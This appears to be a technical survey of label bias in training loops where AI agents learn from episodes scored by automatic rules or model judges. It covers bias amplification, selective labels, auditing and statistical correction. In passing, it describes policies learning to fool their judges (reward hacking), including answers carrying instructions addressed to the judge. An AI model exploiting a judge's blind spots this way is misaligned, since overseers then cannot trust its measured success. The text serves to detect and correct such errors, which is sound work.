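The summary experiment tests the early gain and the plateau but not the reversal, because its filter and final test used the same reference-based measure. In the digit experiment, the researchers selected images separately for each digit because the digits that were easiest to generate would otherwise have dominated the training data. A developer who filters an agent's episodes faces the same problem with easy tasks.

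The linear model also leaves out much of what matters for agents. It has a single true answer, which the model can represent exactly, whereas Yi and colleagues note that language may have no single "true model". The filter is fixed and scores every point by its distance from one centre, so nothing in the model corresponds to a shortcut that the policy discovers halfway through training. The theorem gives good reason to expect early gains followed by drift towards whatever the rule favours, but it doesn't predict how many rounds that takes.

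### How far a copied bias can grow

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a loop with no filter. A model tags photographs, some users post photos with the model's tags while others write their own, and the next model trains on both. Each round adds *m* human labels and *k* model labels to the training set.

Their result depends on a calibration condition that they call uniform faithfulness. Choose a statistic, such as the share of people in cooking photos tagged as female. The training method is faithful with error δ if the model's share is, on average, within δ of the share in its training data, whatever labels that data contains. If this holds, and δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, then after any number of rounds

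bias of the model ≤ δ × (*m* + *k*) ÷ *m*

To see where the formula comes from, suppose one new label in five is human and the bias of the training data has settled at *b*. The model adds δ, so its labels have a bias of *b* + δ, while the human labels have none. The data therefore satisfy *b* = 0.8 × (*b* + δ), which gives *b* = 4δ and a model bias of 5δ. If half the labels are human, the model's bias settles at 2δ. If none are, the formula gives no limit, although the bias does not necessarily grow without bound.

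Whether δ is small depends on how the model chooses its outputs. For example, if nothing in a set of photos of health workers distinguishes doctors from nurses, and two-thirds of the existing labels are "nurse", a model that always picks the most likely label will tag every new photo "nurse". Once there are as many new photos as old ones, the share of "nurse" labels will have risen from 67% to 83%. A model that samples its labels, choosing "nurse" two-thirds of the time, makes more mistakes but leaves the share at 67%.

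Taori and Hashimoto's experiments span the range from stable to unstable:

| Statistic | Human data | First model | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images classified as dogs | 50% | about 50% | up 0.8 points |
| People tagged female, in activities where women are the majority | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Quotation marks per text, sampled | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per text, likeliest text | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

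In all four rows, the model supplied 80% of the new labels. When it supplied 50%, the share of dogs rose by only 0.3 points, but the share of people tagged female still reached 95% after 16 rounds. The first model's error of 20 points was so large that doubling it would exceed 100%, so the bound offered no protection. In activities where men were the majority, the tags became more male. The dog classifier became more accurate overall as its dataset grew, even as its bias increased, so rising accuracy doesn't show that a loop is free of bias.

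The result in the last row broke the bound for that number of rounds. Beam search, the method used there, looks for the most probable text instead of sampling, so it doesn't meet the faithfulness condition. When the researchers deliberately overfitted the model to make it behave more like a sampler, the count ended at 0.8 instead of 5.7, but the text was less coherent and repeated more of the training data.

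The bound applies only loosely to agents. Taori and Hashimoto assume that every model label enters the data regardless of quality and that the inputs never change, whereas an agent's rule selects among episodes and the agent's actions determine its inputs. Reinforcement learning also violates faithfulness because it is designed to make well-scored behaviour more common than it was in the data. The role of *m* does carry over to agents. A fixed share of labels from outside the loop keeps correcting the data, while a single batch of good labels at the start matters less every round.

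### Preferences that the filter leaves open

A rule usually accepts many ways of doing a task. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues ask which of these ways survive repeated retraining. They use iterated learning, a model cognitive scientists use to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the last.

Each learner starts with the same prior, a set of initial preferences among hypotheses about how to do the task. It receives data from its predecessor and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, so a hypothesis ends up with more weight if it fits the data and had a high prior. A filter then rules out some hypotheses. The learner picks the most probable one that remains and uses it to generate data for its successor.

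Ren and colleagues prove that, after enough generations, all the belief ends up on one hypothesis, which is a peak of the prior (not necessarily the highest) among the hypotheses that the filter allows. A slight initial preference can therefore become total, even if the filter treats the alternatives equally. Starting each round from the original model, as STaR does, doesn't prevent this, because the theorem already assumes that every learner starts from the same prior. The result does depend on the assumption that learners pick the most probable hypothesis, much as the result in the nurse example depended on picking the most likely label.

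One experiment asked language models to infer which of five objects switch on a light. The researchers named one object "screen" and added an irrelevant sentence about turning off the screen afterwards, which made the models favour rules in which the screen has no effect. After repeated learning without a filter, a version of GPT-3.5 produced rules that explained 5.6 of the eight starting examples on average, and the screen had no effect in 80% of the rules. When a program checked each rule against the examples, the rules explained 7.4 of them, and the screen had no effect in any of the rules. The check removed errors that it could detect, but it could not correct the bias about the screen because the examples were consistent with the screen either working the light or having no effect.

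A filter that targets the preference can keep it from growing. When GPT-3.5 repeatedly invented acronyms based on its own earlier examples, the share of acronyms that were common words rose from 50% to 96%. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that were not common words, the share stayed at 50%.

Ren and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model over many rounds, with another language model ranking its answers by helpfulness. The answers kept getting longer. Instructing the ranking model to favour concise answers slowed the growth and kept the answers helpful, but too strong an instruction made them less helpful. This experiment is weaker evidence for the theory because the ranking model may itself have favoured long answers. In that case, the growth came from bias in the ranking rather than from a tendency that the ranking neither rewarded nor penalised.

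### Error rates that change with the policy

The theorems above assume a rule with fixed properties. A rule's code may stay the same throughout training, but its error rates depend on the episodes the policy produces.

In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models solved problems and then judged one another's solutions without an answer key. The judge mentioned earlier was Qwen2.5-72B, which rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, the weaker model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, the stronger one. The share rejected is the true-negative rate, which J can never exceed, so J was at most 0.17 for Qwen3-32B's solutions. Almost all the judges tended to reject a smaller share of wrong solutions when the model that wrote them was stronger.

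Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong models more often make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, which gives a well-organised wrong answer. An automatic review of the solutions found fewer surface errors as the models got stronger, which supports this explanation.

Filtering helps less as a policy improves. Before filtering, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points on a set of fairly easy mathematics problems. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, it caught more of the weaker model's mistakes, which narrowed the gap to 2.5 points.

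Zhou and colleagues measured all this on fixed outputs from different models, not during training. A single policy may change differently as it trains. Judging it might even get harder more quickly, because training rewards the mistakes that the judge misses.

There is less evidence from training itself. Gupta and Joshi report that, when a weak judge scored medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. In one run with majority voting, where the policy is also the judge, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. Gupta and Joshi describe growing error as a hypothesis for rules that compare answers with a trusted reference, and Zhang found no such growth with leaky programming tests.

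*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of a false acceptance as a property of each mistake, not of the checker as a whole. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of ordinary mistakes but every mistake of one special kind, which makes up a tenth of the total. It accepts 19% of all mistakes. A second, equally good check that also accepts every special mistake would leave 10.9% of the original mistakes, even if the two checks err independently on ordinary ones. That is about three times the 3.6% that would remain if the second check accepted only 19% of what the first let through, and over nine-tenths of the remaining mistakes are of the special kind. Retraining on accepted episodes has a similar effect, because each round removes the mistakes that the rule can catch and leaves the rest. A false-positive rate measured on another model's mistakes, or on artificial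 ones, can therefore be badly misleading.

### Outcomes that the agent never sees

A retraining loop can also prevent its own errors from being detected. A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only after hiring them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses these examples to define selective labels, where one possible decision leaves the outcome unknown.

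An agent that trains on its own episodes gets no data about approaches it doesn't try. If a rule wrongly rejects solutions that use a certain tool, training makes the agent use the tool less. Eventually the agent stops using it, and nobody can discover the mistake from new episodes. Repairing the rule then has no effect, because the agent no longer produces solutions with that tool for the rule to accept. The Go program that resigned winnable games would have had this problem if its developers had not made it play some games to the end.

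*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs an extreme case. Of the loan applicants, 90% are in group A and 10% are in group B, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has a single adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum. A higher θ raises the predicted chance of repayment for group B and lowers it for group A. The best choice on full data is θ = 0, which treats both groups alike and accepts everyone.

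But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender accepts only group B. All of these borrowers repay, so retraining on their records pushes θ to its maximum. The lender then confidently rejects 90% of the population and never sees a record that contradicts this decision. The example is a worst case, because it relies on a model too simple to predict that both groups will repay. Still, selection alone produces the error, since every label is correct and the applicants don't react to the model.

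*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in systems where a small model predicts which tasks are worth running on a large model. The small model learns only from the tasks it lets through, so if it undervalues a kind of task and rejects it, it gets no data to correct the error. Choosing more randomly among the tasks above its threshold doesn't help, because those below the threshold are still never run. The system has to run some of the rejected tasks too, at a known rate.

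The developer can then correct for the selection by weighting each outcome by the inverse of the probability that the system ran the task. Suppose the system runs all of 500 familiar tasks and a random 2% of 500 unfamiliar ones.

| Tasks | Run | Succeeded | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 familiar | 500 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 500 unfamiliar | 10 | 8 | 50 | 400 |

The raw success rate is 308 out of 510, or 60%. The weighted rate is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%, which is correct if 8 in 10 is typical of the unfamiliar tasks. The agent does better on the tasks it mostly avoids, but this barely affects the raw rate because those tasks contribute only 10 of the 510 records.

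Weighting makes the estimate less certain because each unfamiliar episode stands for 50. With 7 successes instead of 8, the estimate would have been 65%. If the probability of running a task is zero, the weight is undefined and no calculation can recover the missing outcome. How often a system must run rejected tasks when the policy and the tasks keep changing is an open question, according to Wang and colleagues. Weighting also corrects only for which outcomes the developer sees. If the rule mislabels the unfamiliar episodes, the weights multiply those mistakes by 50.

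### Damped and amplifying loops

Valdrighi and colleagues restate a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues that gives a general test for stability. Suppose a developer deploys two slightly different versions of a model. They bring about different data, and retraining on those data gives two new versions. The distance between the new versions is at most

(εβ ÷ γ) × the distance between the old versions

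Here ε is how much the data change when the model changes, and β ÷ γ limits how much the retrained model changes when the data change. If εβ ÷ γ is below 1, differences shrink every round and the loop settles at the same point wherever it starts. For example, if ε is 0.5 and β ÷ γ is 1.2, the product is 0.6, so a disturbance shrinks to less than a tenth of its original size in five rounds. If ε doubles, the product is 1.2 and convergence is no longer guaranteed, so a small bias may grow with each round.

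The theorem requires a loss function with a single, well-defined minimum, which neural networks don't have, so nobody can simply compute this number for a language-model agent. It also assumes that the developer sees every outcome. The loan example breaks that assumption and fails even though ε is zero. A stable loop can also be inaccurate, as the one-coefficient loop above is when it settles on the wrong answer.

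Still, the results point to the same few conditions:

| | Tends to damp label bias | Tends to amplify it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from outside the loop | A steady share in every round | None, or only at the start |
| How the policy follows its data | Copies behaviours in proportion | Favours the commonest or best-scored behaviour |
| The rule's false positives | Scattered, with no repeatable trigger | Easy for the policy to produce again |
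| Behaviour that the rule undervalues | The agent still tries it at a known rate | The agent stops trying it |

A loop can move from the left column to the right during a single run. A judge that catches most of a weak policy's mistakes may miss most of the mistakes the policy makes once it is stronger. An approach that the agent now tries in 5% of episodes may disappear within a few rounds.

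## How to find label bias

A developer who has only the labels can't tell a biased rule from an accurate one. In the invented example, the rule accepts 33 of 100 episodes. A perfect rule would accept 33 if 33 episodes had succeeded, and a rule that is always wrong would accept 33 if 67 had succeeded. Collecting more episodes doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same labels.

### Why the labels are not enough

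*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves this for reinforcement learning. In its model, every state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor.

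The proof pairs any world with a second one in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*. The corruption function in the second world first undoes this swap and then does what it did in the first. The observed rewards are the same in both worlds, so an agent behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds always add up to 1 per step, so the more it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. So if the corruption can take any form, the worst-case shortfall of every agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

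An agent may do badly even if it knows that corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues also construct worlds in which at most two states are corrupt and high rewards are common. Even an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can do almost as badly as possible there, because the state that looks best may be corrupt.

An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so if a corrupt state overstates its own reward, no other observation contradicts it. The solution is to get information about the state from another source. For example, an agent might be able to observe the rewards of both state A and state B from either state, with at most one of the two states corrupting what the agent observes there.

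| Feedback | Observed from A | Observed from B | Possible true rewards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A = 0 | B = 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Independent | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 0, B = 1 | (0, 1) |

In general, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state from a state known to be safe. It can also do so if at most *q* states are corrupt and it can observe each state from more than 2*q* others, because most observations of each state are then correct. For labelling rules, the equivalent of the safe state is an oracle, and the equivalent of the many observing states is a set of rules that seldom fail together. The labels alone aren't enough to tell whether either condition holds.

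### Auditing a random sample

The most direct method is to have an oracle judge some of the episodes:

1. Take a batch of episodes from the current policy and separate the ones that the rule accepted from the ones it rejected.
2. Draw a random sample from each group.
3. Have the oracle judge the sampled episodes without seeing the rule's labels.
4. Weight the results by the size of each group, and report each rate with an interval.

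Suppose a batch of 10,000 episodes has the proportions of the invented example, and the developer audits 200 episodes from each group.

| Rule's label | Episodes in the batch | Audited | Successes found | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3,300 | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| Rejected | 6,700 | 200 | 66 | 134 |

The rule accepted 33% of the batch. In this audit, 85% of the accepted episodes and 33% of the rejected ones succeeded, so the true success rate is 0.33 × 0.85 + 0.67 × 0.33 = 50%. Accepted successes make up 28% of the batch, so the rule accepts 56% of successes. By the same calculation, it accepts 10% of failures.

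If the developer pooled the 400 audited episodes without weights, the rule would seem to accept 72% of successes (170 of 236) and 18% of failures (30 of 164). Both figures are too high because accepted episodes make up half of the audit but only a third of the batch.

An audit can find no errors even when the labeller makes some. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a judge that raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. A judge with a true rate of 3.6% would pass the same test about one time in 40. This uncertainty matters when real faults are rare. If 5% of episodes were faulty, all of the judge's alarms would be genuine at the observed rate of zero, but only 55% would be at a rate of 3.6%.

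Random audits also miss rare errors. If an exploit makes up 1% of accepted episodes, a sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one case. If it makes up 0.1%, the chance is 18%. Such a rare exploit still matters, because even a shortcut that starts in one episode in 10,000 can eventually become the dominant behaviour when the agent repeatedly imitates its accepted episodes.

### Recovering true success

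Oracle judgments are expensive, so a developer may want to measure the rule's error rates once and use them to correct later batches. Measured success equals the false-positive rate plus J times true success. Rearranging this gives

true success = (measured success − false-positive rate) ÷ J

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to correct for errors in medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews its properties. In the invented example, it gives (0.33 − 0.10) ÷ 0.46 = 0.50, which matches the true value.

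The estimate has three sources of uncertainty: the measured success rate and the two audited acceptance rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula for its variance:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *t*)² × *f*(1 − *f*) ÷ *m*₀ + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ J²

Here *p* is the measured success rate over *n* episodes and *t* is the estimated true success rate. The rule accepted a share *f* of the *m*₀ audited failures and a share *s* of the *m*₁ audited successes. Halving J quadruples the variance if everything else stays the same.

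Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 audited answers narrow the interval to less than 10 points. In that example, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and measured success is 30%. The formula therefore estimates true success at zero, which makes the interval narrower because it can extend only upwards. By the same variance formula, the invented rule would need about 1,200 audited episodes, half of them successes, for an interval of that width. Judging a plain random sample of the batch would take about 385 episodes, and the weighted audit above would take about 350. The correction formula is therefore worth using only if one audit can serve many batches.

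Lee and colleagues need fewer labels because they first audit a pilot sample of about ten items of each kind, then collect more of the kind that contributes more uncertainty. In the invented example, the best split between kinds would save only about 6% of the labels.

If the audit is small, the corrected estimate can be too imprecise to be much use. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

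### When old error rates stop applying

The correction also assumes that the rates still hold. The next table applies the original rates to later rounds of the imitation example.

| Rounds of training | Measured success | True success | Measured minus true | Formula with the original rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 50% | −17 points | 0.50 |
| 1 | 57% | 85% | −28 points | 1.02 |
| 5 | 65% | 63% | +2 points | 1.20 |
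| 10 | 75% | 22% | +53 points | 1.41 |

A success rate can't be higher than 1, so a result of 1.41 proves that the rule's error rates have changed. At the original rates, the rule would accept 56% of episodes if every episode succeeded, so the measured success rate couldn't be higher than that. Edwards and colleagues explain that a value below 0 or above 1 means the assumed error rates are incompatible with the data.

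However, a plausible value can still be wrong. If a policy produced 20% honest successes, 30% shortcuts and 50% ordinary failures, the invented rule would accept about 36% of its episodes. The formula would then estimate true success at 57%, almost three times the real 20%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's rates measured on one model's answers can be badly misleading when applied to another's. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Its J was about 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

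| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | – |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared rates, the correction made a wrong conclusion much worse and attached a confident interval to it. Separate rates removed the false confidence, but the interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ is an alternative that starts from the oracle's own results for each model:

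estimate = oracle's success rate in the audit + λ × (judge's acceptance rate in the batch − its acceptance rate in the audit)

PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance of its estimate. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the audit. Here the PPI++ estimate had the right direction but overstated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting any correction. The correction can still be wrong when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the models were practically tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the formula with shared rates again found a clear lead for Qwen. Versions of a policy before and after training are also two different models, so the same problem can make helpful training look harmful,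 or the reverse.

### Looking for triggers

An overall error rate can hide a trigger, such as the shortcut in the invented example. In the audit of 10,000 episodes, about 24 of the 30 failures found among the accepted episodes would use the shortcut. Someone who read those 30 would probably notice the shortcut.

To find less obvious triggers, the developer can list features of the episodes, such as length, answer format, tools used and kind of task. The developer can then compare the rule's acceptance rate with and without each feature, separately for failures and successes. If the two were combined, a feature that is common among accepted episodes only because it accompanies good work could be mistaken for a trigger.

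If this search tests 100 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance threshold, about five will look like triggers by chance, so the developer should check any candidate on fresh episodes. If a trigger is confirmed, its conditional advantage gives some indication of whether the policy will adopt it. The search covers only features that somebody listed.

An audit of existing episodes can't reveal triggers that the policy has never produced. Developers can look for them by writing deliberately bad answers and submitting them to the rule. Huang and colleagues did this with 13 kinds of bad answer, including gibberish, instructions addressed to the judge and explanations in place of an answer, on 471 mathematics questions. Of the six kinds that the study highlights, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 16.6% of the explanations and at most 2.6% of each of the other five. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B,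 accepted 77.9% of the explanations.

Probing can overstate the danger, because a search may find triggers that a policy wouldn't. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that searched for the words most likely to fool each judge. It produced false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions to an answer fooled judges based on Llama models 27.5% to 58% of the time, and those based on Qwen and Gemma models at most 23%.

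### Comparing several rules

A second rule can also provide independent information. *Snorkel* (2017) describes a system in which developers write many rough labelling rules. A "label model" then estimates each rule's accuracy without any true labels, by treating the true label as a hidden variable and choosing the accuracies that best explain the rules' outputs.

A case with three rules shows how this can work. Suppose the rules err independently, and each errs equally often on successes and failures. Give each rule a score of 2 × accuracy − 1, so that a coin flip scores 0 and a perfect rule scores 1. For any two rules,

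2 × (share of episodes on which they agree) − 1 = product of their scores

If rules A and B agree on 74% of episodes, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the products of their scores are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 fit these products and correspond to accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. But scores of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 fit equally well, and would mean all three rules are usually wrong. This is the mirror image from the impossibility proof, so the developer has to assume that the rules are mostly better than chance.

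In five applications, Snorkel's weighted votes were between 0.1 and 7.0 points more accurate than a simple majority vote. The method takes little effort once the rules exist, because it needs no oracle.

Estimating each rule's accuracy from its agreement with other rules fails when the rules share errors. *Snorkel* gives an extreme example with ten rules, of which five are good and independent and the other five are copies of one coin flip. A label model that assumes independence rates the copies 100% accurate and the good rules 50%, because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. The copies always agree with one another, while each good rule agrees with the coin half the time.

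The developer can try to detect which rules depend on each other. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) added copies of a random rule to a set of real rules that find links between chemicals and diseases in text. A model that assumed the rules were independent rated the copies as more reliable, while one that learned the dependencies kept the copies from outvoting the real rules. But Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, show that including dependencies that don't exist can cause substantial errors, even when those dependencies look sensible.

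*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) applies a label model to AI checkers and assumes that their errors are independent once the true outcome is known. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well this assumption holds for language-model judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority opinion of 100 people.

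The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth depends on φ, the average correlation between two judges' errors:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

With an error correlation of φ = 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13 = 2.2 independent votes, and adding similar judges could never raise that above 1 ÷ 0.391 = 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Methods that weight the judges by accuracy closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the reference answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

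Disagreement between rules is therefore a good reason to send an episode to the oracle, but agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. A developer who audits only disagreements will miss the errors that the rules share, so some of the audited episodes have to be chosen at random.

### Exempting episodes from the rule

A rule that stops or discards episodes also removes the evidence that it was wrong. The remedy is to exempt a random share of episodes from the rule, as AlphaGo Zero did with resignations, and have the oracle judge the ones that the rule would have stopped or discarded.

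Exempting episodes takes extra computing time and allows any damage that an emergency stop would have prevented, so this method suits simulations better than real machines. It also yields fewer useful cases than exemptions, because the rule would have stopped only some of the exempted episodes. If a developer exempts 100 of 5,000 episodes and the rule would have stopped 20 of the 100, the developer has only 20 cases for estimating the rate of wrongful stops. Even if all 20 go on to fail, the true rate could still be as high as 17%.

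### Planting known faults

A developer can create episodes whose true outcome is known instead of asking an oracle what happened. Mohammadi did this with a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handled each request correctly, and a program then changed one step and replayed the run. A faulty run might skip the eligibility check before a refund or add an invented promise to the final reply. This produced 300 faulty runs of six types and 100 correct runs.

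One judge, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six fault types left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not detect them. Yet it flagged 34% to 76% of those runs as faulty, depending on the type. Someone who measured only the share of faults flagged would wrongly conclude that the judge could detect some of them.

The explanation is that the judge also flagged many correct runs. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with its clean parent, the correct run from which it was made:

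paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

This is J measured on matched pairs, and it is zero for the four types that left the reply unchanged. Matching is essential because some faults could occur only in refunds, which the judge often flagged even without a fault. It flagged 13 of 17 full refunds but none of 50 requests that the agent correctly escalated for other reasons. Subtracting the judge's overall false-alarm rate of 33% from its highest flag rate of 76% would give an apparent detection rate of 43 points, when the real figure is zero.

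| Checker | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hand-written rules | 67% | 0% | +0.60 |
| 14B judge, sees only the reply | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| 14B judge, checks every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| 8B judge, checks every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The 8-billion-parameter judge had the highest detection rate in the table because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Flag rates were also misleading when Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on newer software. They fell to between 20% and 26% on the four undetectable types, although the judge's input had not changed and paired discrimination stayed at zero.

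Planted faults also showed that the best judge missed most invented promises. It flagged only 18% of them, though it flagged every fault that left the reply unchanged. The promises used four different sentences, and almost all the flagged promises used the same one. The judge flagged an apology with a voucher 8 times out of 8, but the other three sentences only once in 42 attempts. Taking a majority vote over three samples from the same judge tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because none of the samples flagged most of the missed promises.

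The method's weakness is that real faults may differ from planted ones. When a language model ran the support desk for 60 episodes, the rules and an outcome check found 13 faulty episodes, in all of which the agent had stopped too early. A judge that checked every step flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. The real agent often ended with a reply that sounded like a solution, but the planted early stops never included such a reply. The test also covers only one simulated business and two small judges, so its rates may not apply elsewhere. The method needs no oracle labels, but someone has to build a simulation in which the correct result is certain.

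### Tracking an oracle during training

Audits need to be repeated during training because error rates change with the policy. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training questions at every saved version of their model, generated new answers, and compared the training rule's reward with GPT-4o's verdicts. The two diverged at around step 450, when the policy had learned to fool the judge used in training. With 1,000 questions, chance can move an estimate near 50% by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so the method detects small exploits later than large ones.

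The gap between measured and true average reward can be misleading. In the imitation example, measured and true success are only 2 points apart after five rounds because the rule's false negatives and false positives almost cancel, even though 37% of the episodes use the shortcut by then. A constant gap can also be fairly harmless, as it was in Zhang's experiment with leaky programming tests. Tracking the false negative and false positive rates separately avoids both problems.

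Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the policy's own outputs, at least at the start and end of training, and breaking the results down by problem and category. In one experiment they cite, models trained on their own majority answers maintained or improved their average success, but lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%.

Checking only part of the data takes less work. In another study in the survey, a small language model rechecked about 10% of the answers that a rule rejected, which gave a running estimate of false negatives. This method can't detect exploits, because the rule accepts them and the model rechecks only rejected answers.

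### When the auditor is wrong

All of these estimates assume the oracle is correct. If the rule is more accurate than the oracle, the audit mostly measures the oracle's mistakes. Suppose 1% of accepted episodes are failures and the oracle misjudges 5% of episodes at random. About 6% of accepted episodes would then be counted as failures in the audit, and more than four-fifths of those would be successes that the oracle misjudged.

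Human labels have error rates this high or higher. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used set of human judgments on steps of mathematical reasoning, are wrong. People can also disagree about what counts as success. The experts who reviewed web agents disagreed in about one case in ten. A second reviewer can settle some of these cases. The reviewer should see a random sample of the episodes on which the oracle and the rule agree, as well as those on which they disagree, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss the mistakes they share.

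Model auditors are cheaper than human ones, and they can be very reliable on simple comparisons. For example, GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators when Huang and colleagues had it compare answers with a key. On open-ended work, a model auditor may make the same mistakes as a judge or policy built on a similar model. Evidence from running code, such as the witness patches and counterexamples in the SWE-Gym audit, reduces this risk because part of the verdict no longer depends on a model's judgment.

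A policy can learn to fool the auditor without training on its verdicts. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, policies trained against judges that reason before answering produced text that also fooled the separate "gold" judge used to check them. The gap between the training reward and the auditor's reward can then stay small while true success falls. Training on the auditor's verdicts makes this more likely, and so makes the audit less useful. To detect the problem, the developer needs a different kind of check, such as having people read a random sample of the episodes that both judges accepted.

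## How to correct label bias

Developers have removed some errors at their source by keeping the value estimate at a timeout, scoring broken tool calls as failures, and repairing unfair SWE-Gym tests. For errors that remain after an audit has measured them, developers can adjust the labels, improve the rule, pay for true labels on some tasks, or change how training uses a label.

### Correcting labels with known error rates

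If a rule's errors are random, the Rogan-Gladen formula can correct single labels as well as the success rate of a whole batch:

corrected label = (label − false-positive rate) ÷ J

With the invented example's false-positive rate of 0.10 and J of 0.46, an accepted episode counts as 0.90 ÷ 0.46 = 1.96, and a rejected one as −0.10 ÷ 0.46 = −0.22. No single corrected label is right, but the averages for successes and failures are:

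| Kind of episode | Acceptance rate | Average corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| True success | 56% | 1.00 |
| All failures | 10% | 0.00 |
| Ordinary failure | about 2% | −0.17 |
| Failure by the shortcut | 80% | 1.52 |

After the correction, the shortcut still has a higher average label than a true success, because the correction rescales every label in the same way and can't change which behaviour the rule accepts most often. The correction would work here only if the false positives were spread evenly over all the failures.

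El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, adapt the formula to reinforcement learning. Using the corrected labels in ordinary GRPO has no effect, because subtracting the group's average removes the constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor J. They therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true outcomes. They estimate the variance of those outcomes by subtracting the part due to labelling errors from the variance of the corrected labels. In the invented example this gives 1.045 − 0.795 = 0.25, the correct variance when half the outcomes are successes. The divisor falls from 1.02 to 0.5, so the advantages roughly double.

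They also use Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With this variant, the correction divides every advantage by J. Their experiments use one pair of error rates for all questions, so the correction changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty exactly as multiplying the penalty by J would. A developer should compare the correction with that simpler change.

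In their first tests, El Mansouri and colleagues flipped labels at random. The table shows accuracy with Dr. GRPO when the rule accepted 30% of failures and rejected 40% of successes. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems.

| Model and test | Correct labels | Noisy labels | Noisy labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
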